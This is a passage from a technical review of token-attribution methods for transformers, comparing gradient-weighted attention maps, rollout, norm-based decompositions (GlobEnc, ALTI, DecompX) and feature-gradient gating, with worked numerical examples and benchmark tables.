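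| LIBERO, only top 70% visible (higher is better) | 80.0 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 86.0 |

GRAF-VLA has a large advantage on Meta-World. On LIBERO, raw attention from the early layers does better when the test hides or reveals only a few patches, which is when a ranking matters most. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that LIBERO's second camera lets the robot compensate for missing patches. They tuned GRAF-VLA's settings for each set of tasks, using similar success rates with different random seeds, but did not tune AGVP's.

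The methods rank differently in another of their tests, even on Meta-World. The robot always acted on clean images, and Agrawal and colleagues measured only how far its planned actions would have shifted if it had seen the damaged ones. Hiding the 40 percent of patches that GRAF-VLA ranked highest shifted the actions by 18.05, while hiding AGVP's top 40 percent shifted them by 19.03. A larger shift is better. So the patches that changed the next movement most were not always the ones the robot needed to finish the task.

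## What gradient-weighted attention maps leave out

TransMM and most of its successors build a token map from attention weights and their gradients. In a model with only self-attention, the matrix $R$ starts as the identity, and each layer updates it as follows:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \left(\nabla A_h \odot A_h\right)^+, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R .$$

Feed-forward networks, value vectors and normalization don't appear in these formulas, but they still affect the result, because the gradient has to pass backward through every operation between an attention map and the output. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* gives this as an advantage over rollout. How fully a component enters the map depends on where it sits:

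| Component | How it affects the map |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | Directly, as one factor of each product |
| Values and output projection | Through the gradient, at their actual size |
| Feed-forward networks after the attention map | Through their local slope |
| Feed-forward networks before the attention map | Through the value vectors they helped to form |
| Residual connection | As an identity matrix with a fixed weight of 1 |
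| Layer normalization | Through its local slope |
| Biases | Without an entry of their own |
| Output head | Through the gradient of the chosen class |
| Negative products | Not at all, because TransMM sets them to zero |

### Where each component enters

Gradient-weighted attention maps account for value vectors almost completely, because the gradient for an attention weight depends on both the size and the direction of the token's value vector. But the score treats the attention weights as fixed. If a token changes the prediction because its key draws attention away from other tokens, that layer's map omits this effect.

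Many models also add a constant bias to every value vector. A head's attention weights sum to one, so the bias adds the same amount to the head's output regardless of which tokens the head attends to. TransMM divides this amount among the tokens in proportion to their attention weights, so a token with no useful content can receive a positive score. Kobayashi and colleagues, who split attention outputs into contributions without using gradients, keep the biases in a separate term. The correction in *WISH*, which subtracts a head's average gradient, also happens to cancel the biases.

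A feed-forward network that comes after an attention map affects the map's scores through the network's slope at the current input. One that comes before affects them by changing the attended token's vector, from which its value is computed. In both cases, each score belongs to a pair of positions, so if the network in layer 8 adds 3 to the logit, TransMM has no entry for that contribution.

Normalization also enters through its gradient, so the contributions may not add up to the output. Suppose a simplified normalization divides a vector by its length, and the output is the first number of the result. For the vector $(3, 4)$, the length is 5 and the output is 0.6. The gradient is $(0.128, -0.096)$, and multiplying it by the vector gives contributions of 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero instead of 0.6. The sum is zero for every input because scaling the vector up or down leaves the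 output unchanged. The second number gets a negative score only because increasing it makes the vector longer, which lowers the output.

Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, call such negative signals counterproductive and change the backward pass to avoid them. But the negative sign does reflect a real effect, because the second number held the output down, and removing it would raise the output from 0.6 to 1. A method that discards negative scores and treats the rest as shares of the output will misstate both numbers' contributions.

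Chefer and colleagues treat the residual connection crudely, adding the identity matrix with a weight of 1 in every layer regardless of how much the connection contributed. Huang and colleagues instead estimate a weight for each layer, but they assume that only attention and the residual connection change a token's relevance, which excludes any effect of the feed-forward networks.

Agrawal and colleagues also use the identity to represent the residual connection in GRAF-VLA. As written, their update adds the identity twice, once in the layer's map and once in the running sum, which gives the residual path a weight of 2. Compared with TransMM, this halves the weight of a two-step path relative to a one-step path. Nothing in the model determines which of these weights is right.

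Gradient-weighted attention maps omit negative products by design. *BEE* (2024) describes Gradient Rollout, which uses the same product of attention and gradient but keeps the negative values. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* weights attention by either the signed gradient or its absolute value. Keeping the sign fails when the layers are multiplied, although it seems more faithful. Each entry already measures an effect on the final output, so a path that lowered the logit can contain two negative entries, whose product is positive.

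### Counting an effect twice

Multiplying attention matrices across layers makes sense in rollout because each attention weight describes one step. A gradient-weighted entry describes more than one step, since its gradient covers everything from that layer to the output.

In a hypothetical two-layer model, token A sends information to a relay position in the first layer, and the classification token reads the relay in the second. This path adds 2 to the class logit, while the relay's own token adds nothing. The classification token also reads token B directly in the second layer, adding 1 to the logit. Everything after the attention weights is linear, so these contributions are exact.

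Setting either attention weight on A's path to zero would remove the whole contribution of 2, so both gradient-weighted entries are 2. TransMM multiplies them and gives A a score of 4. The relay's own token gets 2, because the identity matrix treats that token as still fully present in the relay's vector. The last two columns show what happens if every logit is ten times smaller:

| Token | Contribution | TransMM | Contribution, smaller logits | TransMM, smaller logits |
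|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Relay | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the larger logits, A correctly ranks first, but the relay outranks B. With the smaller logits, the relay ranks first and A last, although A still contributes twice as much as B. The first layer's map contains the correct figure for A in the relay's row, but TransMM uses only the classification token's row of the final matrix, so A's score can reach that row only through the multiplication.

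*Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* objects to the multiplication for the same reason. It compares gradient-weighted entries to lengths in metres, whose product is in square metres and can't sensibly be added to a length. It also notes that each attention map in a vision transformer with 197 tokens has 197 × 197 = 38,809 entries. If the explained output is a probability, the contributions spread over these entries are usually far below 1 and their products are smaller still, so information that reached the classification token through other patches can almost vanish from the map.

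### Three small cases

Feed-forward networks cause a different kind of error, which can occur in a single layer. In the first case there is no error at all. Suppose attention mixes two tokens into one position with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The first token's value is $(1, 0)$ and the second's is $(0, 1)$, so the mixture is $(x_1, x_2) = (0.9, 0.1)$. A feed-forward network then computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(10x_2) = 0 + 1 = 1 .$$

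Raw attention gives the first token nine times the score of the second. But the first token falls short of its threshold, so removing it would change nothing. The gradients for the two attention weights are 0 and 10, so the gradient-weighted scores are $0.9 \times 0 = 0$ and $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, which correctly gives the second token all the credit. Kobayashi and colleagues measured such ranking changes in trained models.

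The slope is less helpful when the network's response has levelled off. Suppose a token has an attention weight of 0.9 and a value of 1, and the network computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) .$$

At $x = 0.9$ the output is $0.9 - 0.4 = 0.5$, and the slope is $1 - 1 = 0$. The gradient-weighted score is therefore $0.9 \times 0 = 0$, even though removing the token would reduce the output from 0.5 to 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero would give the correct score of 0.5.

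Biases make this plateau possible. The second ReLU has a bias of −0.5 and affects the output with a slope of −1, so a method that scored biases separately would give this one $-0.5 \times -1 = 0.5$, the entire output. *LibraGrad*'s treatment of activation functions would not help here, because it holds constant the gate that scales the input, which leaves a ReLU's slope unchanged.

A score of zero can be reasonable on a plateau. If a second token also supplied 0.9, removing either one alone would leave the output at 0.5. A single-token deletion test would then give both tokens a score of zero, as the gradient does, and only removing both would show that they mattered.

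In the third case, the feed-forward network uses the vector at its own position. Suppose a language model has just read "Hong", and a feed-forward unit that responds to this word adds 4 to the logit of "Kong". An earlier word adds 2 through attention. If the last position's attention to itself doesn't affect the logit, TransMM gives the earlier word a score of 2 and "Hong" a score of 1. The score for "Hong" is its entry in the identity matrix, so it stays at 1 however much the unit adds to the logit.

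A reader of the heatmap may still notice "Hong", but its score doesn't measure how much the token mattered. GRAF-VLA removes the diagonal from the final matrix, on the grounds that a token's relevance to itself is uninformative by then and would inflate every token's score. That is a fair description of a fixed entry, but in this example removing the diagonal would leave "Hong" with no score.

### Attention is the only route between positions

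The omissions matter less if the aim is only to rank tokens. Only attention moves information between positions, so any influence of one token on a prediction at another position passes through at least one attention weight, and the gradient at that weight reflects what later feed-forward networks do with the information. On this view, a token map needs no separate entry for feed-forward networks, because they process each position separately and have no credit to divide among positions.

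The argument is strongest for image classifiers that predict from the classification token. Without attention from that token to the patches, the model would give every image the same logits. The third case can't arise for a patch, because the model never predicts directly from a patch's position. But in a decoder-only language model, the last position belongs to one of the input tokens, and the feed-forward networks there can use that token without any attention to other positions.

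But the fact that information had to pass through attention doesn't show how much of it the model used. In the second case, the token's information passed through an attention weight, and the token still scored zero. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) add in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* that evidence for a class forms through interactions between patches across layers. They argue that gradient-based and perturbation-based methods often fail to isolate the causal contribution of one patch's internal representation. The defence also depends on the architecture. Mehri and colleagues applied their corrected gradients to MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention, where TransMM would have no attention map to use.

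*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the defence some empirical support. It tested whether attention weights contain enough information to predict what happens when a model can no longer see part of an image. The experiment used four vision-language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before answering, and asked them questions about mathematics, science, documents, code and everyday photographs.

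vStream first groups the image tokens into regions such as objects or blocks of text. For each region and each reasoning step, it records the average attention from the step's words to the region in every head of every layer. A linear formula with one learned weight per head then turns these averages into a score. For a model with 28 layers of 28 heads, the formula has only 784 weights.

To train the formula, Kang and colleagues blocked random sets of regions and measured the fall in the log-probability of the text the model had written. They used 2,000 examples with 32 sets each. In the tests, they compared predicted and actual falls by rank correlation, and also measured the fall after blocking the five highest-scoring regions. Higher is better for both. The ranges cover the averages for the four models, and the times are for Qwen3-VL:

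| Method | Rank correlation | Fall after blocking top five | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.29–0.31 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40–0.41 | 0.29–0.35 | 0.020 |
| Input gradients | 0.62–0.64 | 0.76–0.84 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.69–0.71 | 0.84–0.91 | 2.60 |
| Token activation maps | 0.67–0.69 | 0.95–0.99 | 1.90 |
| vStream | 0.70–0.72 | 0.98–1.02 | 0.024 |

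AttnLRP passes relevance back through every layer, including the feed-forward networks, but vStream matched it with a learned linear formula that uses only attention weights. A plain average of the attention weights did much worse, so they are informative only after the formula has learned which heads to count. The formula's coefficients probably reflect, on average, what the values and later networks do with each head's output. Replacing the formula with a small neural network did not make the predictions more accurate.

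This evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. Kang and colleagues trained vStream to predict the same kind of effect they tested, whereas AttnLRP had no such training. They also removed a region by blocking all attention to it, so the test favours methods based on attention. Some information about the region remains after blocking, because the image encoder has already mixed information between patches. Random scores also reached a correlation of about 0.3, rather than the expected zero. If the calculation adds up scores over sets of regions, larger sets would have larger totals under any method, which would explain the correlation for random scores.

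Kang and colleagues' explanation for why attention predicts the effect of blocking a region covers only the attention pathway. They note that residual connections, normalization and feed-forward networks can transform and redistribute the signal afterwards. They also say they assume a linear relationship between attention and this effect, which may not hold everywhere.

### Adding information from the residual stream

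In *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Šula (2026) found that information from the rest of the network improves a token map built from attention and its gradients, so attention and its gradients alone leave out something useful. His method, Feature-Gradient Attribution, keeps TransMM's attention gradients and multiplies the resulting map by a factor for each patch. The factor comes from the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs.

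The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a vector as a combination of many features, most of them inactive. Here it expands 768 numbers into 49,152 features, some of which respond to recognizable things such as fur or printed text. Let $f_t$ be the feature activations for patch $t$, $D$ the matrix that turns them back into a residual vector, and $g_t$ the gradient of the class logit with respect to that vector. Šula multiplies each feature's activation by its gradient and adds up the results:

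$$s_t = \sum_k (D^\top g_t)_k\, f_{t,k} .$$

He then measures how far each score lies above or below the median patch, in units of a robust standard deviation, and converts this distance $\hat{s}_t$ into a gate:

$$w_t = \exp\left(\log(c_{\max})\,\tanh(\kappa\,\hat{s}_t)\right).$$

With $c_{\max} = 10$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, a patch at the median gets a gate of 1, a patch one unit above it gets about 2.9, and a patch one unit below gets about 0.35. In three chosen layers, the gate multiplies the patch's column in the gradient-weighted map. As Šula writes the formula, this map includes the identity matrix, so the gate also scales the residual entry that TransMM keeps fixed.

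Šula tested the method on chest X-rays from a collection of 33,920 images labelled as COVID-19, other pneumonia or healthy, on endoscopy images of six anatomical landmarks, and on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. He used three measures:

- SaCo masks equal-sized groups of patches separately and checks whether groups with higher scores cause larger falls in the prediction. It gives more weight to pairs of groups whose scores differ more.
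- Faithfulness correlation replaces random sets of 20 patches with the image's average value and correlates their total score with the change in the logit.
- Pixel flipping is a deletion test that starts with the most important patches, so lower is better.

In the control condition, he shuffled the columns of $D$, so that each feature's activation met the gradient for a different feature.

| Images and method | SaCo | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel flipping |
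|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, TransMM | 0.459 | 0.309 | 93.17 |
| X-rays, with gates | 0.507 | 0.442 | 83.06 |
| X-rays, shuffled | 0.434 | 0.319 | 96.66 |
| Endoscopy, TransMM | 0.504 | 0.479 | 94.50 |
| Endoscopy, with gates | 0.656 | 0.525 | 92.82 |
| Endoscopy, shuffled | 0.567 | 0.480 | 95.44 |
| ImageNet, TransMM | 0.250 | 0.314 | 8.83 |
| ImageNet, with gates | 0.337 | 0.358 | 8.52 |
| ImageNet, shuffled | 0.242 | 0.250 | 9.70 |

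The gates improved all nine results, by 10.5 to 34.8 percent on SaCo, 9.7 to 43.0 percent on faithfulness correlation and 1.8 to 10.8 percent on pixel flipping. All the improvements were statistically significant except the one on pixel flipping for endoscopy. Šula chose the layers and gate settings on separate validation images, using the same measures. The smallest gains were on pixel flipping, which depends only on the order of the patches. The other two measures also depend on the sizes of the scores, so the gates may have done more to correct the sizes than to find different patches.

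The gates also made some maps worse. One feature that responds to fur usually raised the scores of relevant patches in photographs of Schipperkes and Border Collies, but it lowered the scores of patches showing a giant panda's fur. Another, which responds to feathers and animal skin, lowered the scores of patches showing parts of vultures and bald eagles that help identify them.

Šula concludes from the shuffled control that the improvement depends on the features' meanings. A derivation in the workshop version, *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating*, weakens this conclusion. Adding up the features cancels the decomposition:

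$$s_t = g_t \cdot (D f_t) = g_t \cdot \hat{x}_t ,$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the residual vector, without its bias. The score is therefore Gradient×Input applied to a slightly simplified vector. It differs from Gradient×Input on the original vector only by the gradient times the reconstruction error. Shuffling $D$ destroys the reconstruction as well as the features' meanings, so the control can't show which of them mattered. Comparing the gates with ones computed from the original vector is a better test of whether the features help.

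The experiment also can't show that feed-forward networks were the missing ingredient. In these pre-norm vision transformers, the product of the residual vector and the gradient splits into one term for the patch's embedding and one for each attention and feed-forward block so far:

$$g_t \cdot x_t = g_t \cdot x_t^{\text{embedding}} + \sum_l g_t \cdot \mathrm{attention}_t^{(l)} + \sum_l g_t \cdot \mathrm{FFN}_t^{(l)} .$$

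If the embedding contributes nothing, a total of 3 could be 2.5 from attention and 0.5 from the feed-forward networks, or the reverse, and the gate would be the same. The improvement might come mostly from the attention outputs, which TransMM already covers in a different form. Testing this would require building one set of gates from the feed-forward terms alone and another from the attention terms alone, then comparing them on the same images.

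## Tracing tokens through values, normalization and feed-forward networks (2020 to 2026)

The gates in Šula's experiment depend on each patch's whole residual vector, which already mixes information from many patches. Another line of research tries to undo that mixing. It writes the vector at each position as a sum of parts, one for each source token:

$$x_i = \sum_j x_{i\leftarrow j} .$$

In the earlier example of a vector $(3, 1)$, the part from token A is $(3, 0)$ and the part from token B is $(0, 1)$. If every component acted on each part separately, a researcher could trace the parts through the model to find what each token contributed to the output. Attention, residual connections and normalization nearly work this way, but feed-forward networks do not. Researchers therefore added the components to their attribution methods in roughly that order, and their results show how much each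 one changes the attribution map.

### Weighted value vectors

Once the attention weights are fixed, the output of attention is already a sum over tokens. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the part that comes from token $j$ as

$$\sum_h \alpha^h_{ij}\, f^h(x_j), \qquad f^h(x) = (xW^h_V + b^h_V)\,W^h_O ,$$

and used the length of this vector as the token's score. They called the approach norm-based analysis, after the mathematical term for length. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 gives a score of 0.08, whereas a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 gives 0.4.

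Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to BERT-base, a 12-layer model, with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that many of BERT's heads put large weights on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage and carries little content. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors those weights multiply are short. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator token, −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens. This supports the idea that a head attends to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect. A heatmap of raw attention weights would show the separator as the most important token in such a head, although it adds almost nothing to the head's output.

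Rarer words also had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but attention weights were nearly unrelated to word frequency (0.06).

In a second experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English translation model five times and used its cross-attention to match each English word with a German one. When they matched the word the decoder had just read, the error rate against human alignments in the best layer was 25.0 percent with vector lengths and 29.8 percent with attention weights. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 percent. When the researchers instead matched the word the decoder was about to produce, the error rates were 41.4 percent with vector lengths and 47.7 percent with attention weights. Vector lengths agreed better with human alignments in both cases, but such agreement is not the same as faithfulness.

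### Residual connections and normalization

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the sum to the whole attention block. The residual connection is easy to include, since it adds $x_i$ to the part that belongs to position $i$ itself. Normalization looks harder because it divides by a standard deviation, which depends on all the parts at once. But the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so for a vector $y = \sum_j y_j$,

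$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta .$$

The equation subtracts each part's own mean and divides every part by $s(y)$, the standard deviation of the complete vector. It is exact, but it does not attribute changes in $s(y)$ to any token.

The simplified normalization in the previous section, which divides a vector by its length, shows the difference. Let token A supply $(3, 0)$ and token B supply $(0, 4)$. The first number of the output is $3/5 = 0.6$, and the decomposition gives all of it to A. The contributions therefore add up to the output, whereas the gradient-based contributions added up to zero. However, B gets a score of zero, even though removing it would raise the first number to 1.

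With these pieces in place, Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much each attention block mixes tokens together. They defined a mixing ratio,

$$r_i = \frac{\big\|\sum_{j \ne i} x_{i\leftarrow j}\big\|}{\big\|\sum_{j \ne i} x_{i\leftarrow j}\big\| + \big\|x_{i\leftarrow i}\big\|} ,$$

which is 0 if a position keeps only its own information and 1 if it keeps only information from other positions. These are the averages over tokens and layers, in percent:

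| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Attention weights and values | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Attention weights and a half share for the residual connection, as in rollout | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Attention weights, values and the actual residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| All of these and normalization | 18.8 | 16.2 |

Rollout therefore overstates the mixing in an average block by a factor of more than two, and the error compounds with depth. If all 12 layers of BERT-base had the average ratio, the path that stays at one position would have a weight of $0.812^{12} \approx 0.08$, compared with $0.514^{12} \approx 0.0003$ under rollout's ratio.

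Part of the explanation is that attention makes vectors shorter. In BERT-base, the value and output matrices shrink a typical vector slightly, and large attention weights often fall on short vectors, such as the separator token's. The ratio also varies with the model and the token. It was 37 percent in the smallest BERT and 15 percent in BERT-large. In the middle and upper layers of BERT-base, it was higher for mask tokens, which the model can fill in only from context.

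Context can still matter when the mixing ratio is low, because even a short vector can change a prediction if later layers respond strongly to it.

### GlobEnc and the second half of the layer

The attention block is only the first half of a layer. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) added the second residual connection and the second normalization, but left out the feed-forward network between them. In its formula, the feed-forward network affects only the standard deviation in the second normalization. That number is the same for all parts at a position, so the feed-forward network cannot change which token ranks highest in any row of a layer's map.

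GlobEnc takes the length of each part to build one matrix per layer, then multiplies the matrices as rollout does. It doesn't need to add an identity matrix because the parts already include the residual connections. Modarressi and colleagues compared the results with Gradient×Input scores on BERT models that they had fine-tuned for three tasks: judging short film reviews (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). These are the average rank correlations:

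| What each layer's matrix includes | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, half share for the residual connection | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured share for the residual connection | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Weighted values | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Weighted values and residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same with the first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
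| The same with both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Values and residual connections account for most of the improvement. The collapse in the fifth row shows that adding components one by one can make the map worse. The learned scales of BERT's two normalizations contain extreme entries that largely cancel each other, so a map that includes only the first normalization keeps a distortion that the second would largely remove.

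Gradient×Input is a questionable reference because its own scores can be wrong. The correlations show that the maps become more like gradient-based ones as they cover more of the layer. The maps are also much faster to compute. Modarressi and colleagues computed all of theirs for 256 examples in 5 seconds, while a gradient method that also measures contributions between every pair of tokens in every layer took about 2 hours.

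### Measuring distance instead of length

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, objected to using a vector's length as its score because length ignores direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel in the sum, yet both get high scores. Computing length also squares every coordinate, which gives too much influence to the few unusually large coordinates that are common in trained transformers.

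Their method, ALTI, instead measures how close each part comes to the complete output $y_i$ of the attention block. It adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, written $\|\cdot\|_1$, and sets the score to zero when the distance exceeds the size of the output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - y_{i\leftarrow j}\|_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\; \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - y_{i\leftarrow k}\|_1\right)} .$$

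Suppose token A supplies $(4, 3)$ and token B supplies $(0, -3)$, so the output is $(4, 0)$. Dividing credit by vector length, 5 for A and 3 for B, would give B three eighths of it, although B only cancelled part of what A supplied. ALTI instead compares each vector's distance from the output with the size of the output, which is 4. A's distance is 3 and B's is 7, so A gets all the credit. The score cannot show that B cancelled anything.

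ALTI multiplies these matrices across layers, again like rollout. Ferrando and colleagues deleted up to half of each text in order of importance and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability. These are the comprehensiveness scores for BERT, where higher is better:

| Method | SST-2 | Yelp reviews | IMDB reviews | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
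| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated Gradients, reduced to lengths | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

To find the source of the gain, they applied both ways of scoring to the same attention-block parts. On SST-2, replacing length with a distance that, like length, squares each coordinate raised the score from 0.134 to 0.300. Switching to absolute differences raised it further to 0.317. Most of the gain therefore came from taking direction into account, and little came from reducing the influence of large coordinates. Adding the second normalization to ALTI made a negligible difference.

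Ferrando and colleagues also compared ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting point, and found that ALTI's scores varied less between them than gradient-based scores did. They count this as robustness, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness, because models with similar accuracy may rely on different words, and a method that ignored the model would give the same scores for all ten.

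ALTI leaves out the feed-forward network and the output head, so it gives the same map for every class. A later extension, ALTI-Logit, connects the scores to a particular logit.

### Why a nonlinear activation blocks the sum

A feed-forward network begins with a matrix multiplication, which acts on each part separately. The activation function $g$ then breaks the pattern, because in general

$$g\Big(\sum_j x_j\Big) \neq \sum_j g(x_j) .$$

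If token A contributes 3 to an inner unit and token B contributes −1, the ReLU of their sum is 2. Applying the ReLU to each part first would give $3 + 0 = 3$. The parts would no longer add up to the vector the model computed, and the error would carry into every later layer.

Some of a unit's output may depend on several tokens jointly. Suppose two tokens each supply 0.6 to a unit with a bias of −1. Together they produce $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6 + 0.6 - 1) = 0.2$, but either one alone produces zero. No calculation can determine each token's true share of the 0.2, so an attribution method needs a rule for dividing it.

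### Two rules with the same result

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, replace the activation function with a straight line through the origin that passes through the unit's actual input and output. If the total input is $x = \sum_j x_j$, the slope of the line is $g(x)/x$, and token $j$ gets

$$x_j\,\frac{g(x)}{x} .$$

In the example with inputs 3 and −1, the slope is $2/2 = 1$, so the tokens get 3 and −1, which add up to the correct output of 2.

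Kobayashi and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on feed-forward blocks, apply Integrated Gradients to the activation function alone, starting from a baseline of zero. They contrast this exact decomposition with DecompX's linear approximation. For one unit, though, the two rules are identical. All the inputs grow in proportion along the path, so token $j$'s share is

$$x_j \int_0^1 g'(\alpha x)\, d\alpha = x_j\,\frac{g(x) - g(0)}{x} = x_j\,\frac{g(x)}{x} ,$$

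because ReLU and GELU are both zero at zero.

Both rules also correct the score for the clipped unit from the previous section, where a token that supplied 0.9 got a gradient-weighted score of zero although the output was 0.5. If we treat the clipped response as a single activation function, DecompX's line has a slope of $0.5/0.9$. Multiplying this slope by 0.9 gives the token a score of 0.5, the same as Integrated Gradients.

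For the earlier response built from two ReLUs, the attribution depends on how a method treats the bias of −0.5. DecompX divides each bias among the tokens in proportion to the absolute dot product of the bias with each token's part, so a single token receives the whole bias and gets $0.9 - (0.9 - 0.5) = 0.5$. Kobayashi and colleagues keep the biases as a separate term, so the token gets $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$ and the bias gets 0.5. Both attributions sum to the output of 0.5, but only the one from DecompX shows that the token mattered.

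Under either treatment of biases, the shared rule misses the effect of a token that switches a unit off. Suppose token A contributes 1 to a ReLU unit's input and token B contributes −3. The total is −2, so the unit outputs zero and the rule assigns zero to both tokens, even though the output would have been 1 without B. Shapley values, which average a token's effect over every combination of the other tokens, would give A 0.5 and B −0.5.

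Kobayashi and colleagues tried Shapley values on the smallest BERT, using only ten short texts. They measured about as much overall mixing as with Integrated Gradients, but one 15-token input took more than 15 minutes instead of less than a second.

A line through the origin and Integrated Gradients could still give different attributions in the gated feed-forward networks of many recent language models. Each inner unit in these networks multiplies two numbers that both depend on the tokens. Integrated Gradients divides the product between the two factors, but a single line through the origin doesn't determine how to divide it.

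### DecompX: keeping the vectors until the end

GlobEnc and ALTI reduce each token's part of a vector to a single number in every layer before combining the layers. Suppose token A's part is $(1, 0)$ and the next layer uses only the second coordinate. A then contributes nothing through that path, but multiplying lengths across layers still gives A a score for it.

DecompX avoids this by carrying the vectors themselves through the whole model. Each position keeps one vector per input token, and attention mixes these vectors with the same weights and matrices that the model uses:

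$$z_{i\leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\, x_{j\leftarrow k}\, W^h_V W^h_O .$$

The vectors then pass through normalization, the residual connections, the feed-forward network and finally the output head. The result is one signed number per token and class, and the numbers for a class add up to its logit. DecompX would also credit "Hong" for activating the feed-forward unit that predicts "Kong", which gradient-weighted attention could not do.

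DecompX still treats the attention weights as constants, just as gradient-weighted attention does.

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT-base with four datasets, including QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. They replaced the highest-ranked tokens with mask tokens and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability, averaged over different amounts of masking. Higher is better:

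| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with the feed-forward network | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX leads by a wide margin on every dataset. The second row is the table's most direct test of the effect of omitting the feed-forward network, because it adds only that network to GlobEnc. The gain is small, between 0.005 and 0.035.

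Modarressi and colleagues also removed components from DecompX one at a time. Omitting the feed-forward network lowered the score significantly, and omitting the output head lowered it even more. Omitting the biases had little effect on the score, but the attribution scores no longer added up to the logit, and special tokens such as the separator received disproportionate weight. DecompX without feed-forward networks or biases still did better than GlobEnc, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from keeping the vectors separate between layers.

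The result for the output head may partly reflect the loss of signs from the scores. Without the head there is no logit to divide among the words, so Modarressi and colleagues used the lengths of the final vectors, which have no sign. Signs matter in this test because masking a word that counts against the predicted class raises that class's probability, so a method that ranks such a word near the top loses points.

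The main comparison has the same problem. Every competing method had unsigned scores, including the gradient methods, whose scores Modarressi and colleagues reduced to vector lengths. Gradient×Input with a dot product would have produced signed scores for the predicted class with almost no extra computation. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of DecompX's lead comes from tracing tokens through the network and how much comes from having signed scores that show which tokens support the prediction.

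### How far feed-forward networks change the mixture

In the 2023 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much a layer's feed-forward network changes the ranking of token contributions. They computed one minus the rank correlation between the layer's contribution maps just before and just after the network. A score of 0 means that the ranking did not change.

They did this for eleven versions of BERT and RoBERTa and for two small decoders, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and OPT (125 million). On Wikipedia text, the feed-forward network changed the maps by an average of 0.21 per layer in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2 (rank correlations of 0.79 and 0.85). Normalization changed them more, by 0.27 and 0.38. Feed-forward networks changed the maps most in layers 3 and 9 to 11 of BERT-base and in the early layers of GPT-2.

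Kobayashi and colleagues then looked at which pairs of tokens the networks bring closer together, by subtracting the earlier map from the later one. Many of the most strongly amplified pairs form a unit of meaning:

- In the lower layers of BERT, many pairs were pieces of one word or words from a fixed phrase, such as "soap" and "opera" or "art" and "deco".
- In layer 11 of BERT, many were two occurrences of the same word, such as "highway" and "highway".
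- In layer 3 of GPT-2, the network increased the contribution of "rather" to "than" in a sentence that began "She loves math rather than".
- In layer 12 of BERT, it increased the contribution of "Tokyo" to the mask token after "Tokyo is the capital of".

Simple co-occurrence does not explain the pattern, since the correlation between amplification and how often two word pieces appear together was only 0.06 to 0.14. The categories are less certain, because one researcher assigned them by hand to the top 50 pairs in each layer. Some highly ranked pairs, especially in the later layers of GPT-2, have no obvious connection.

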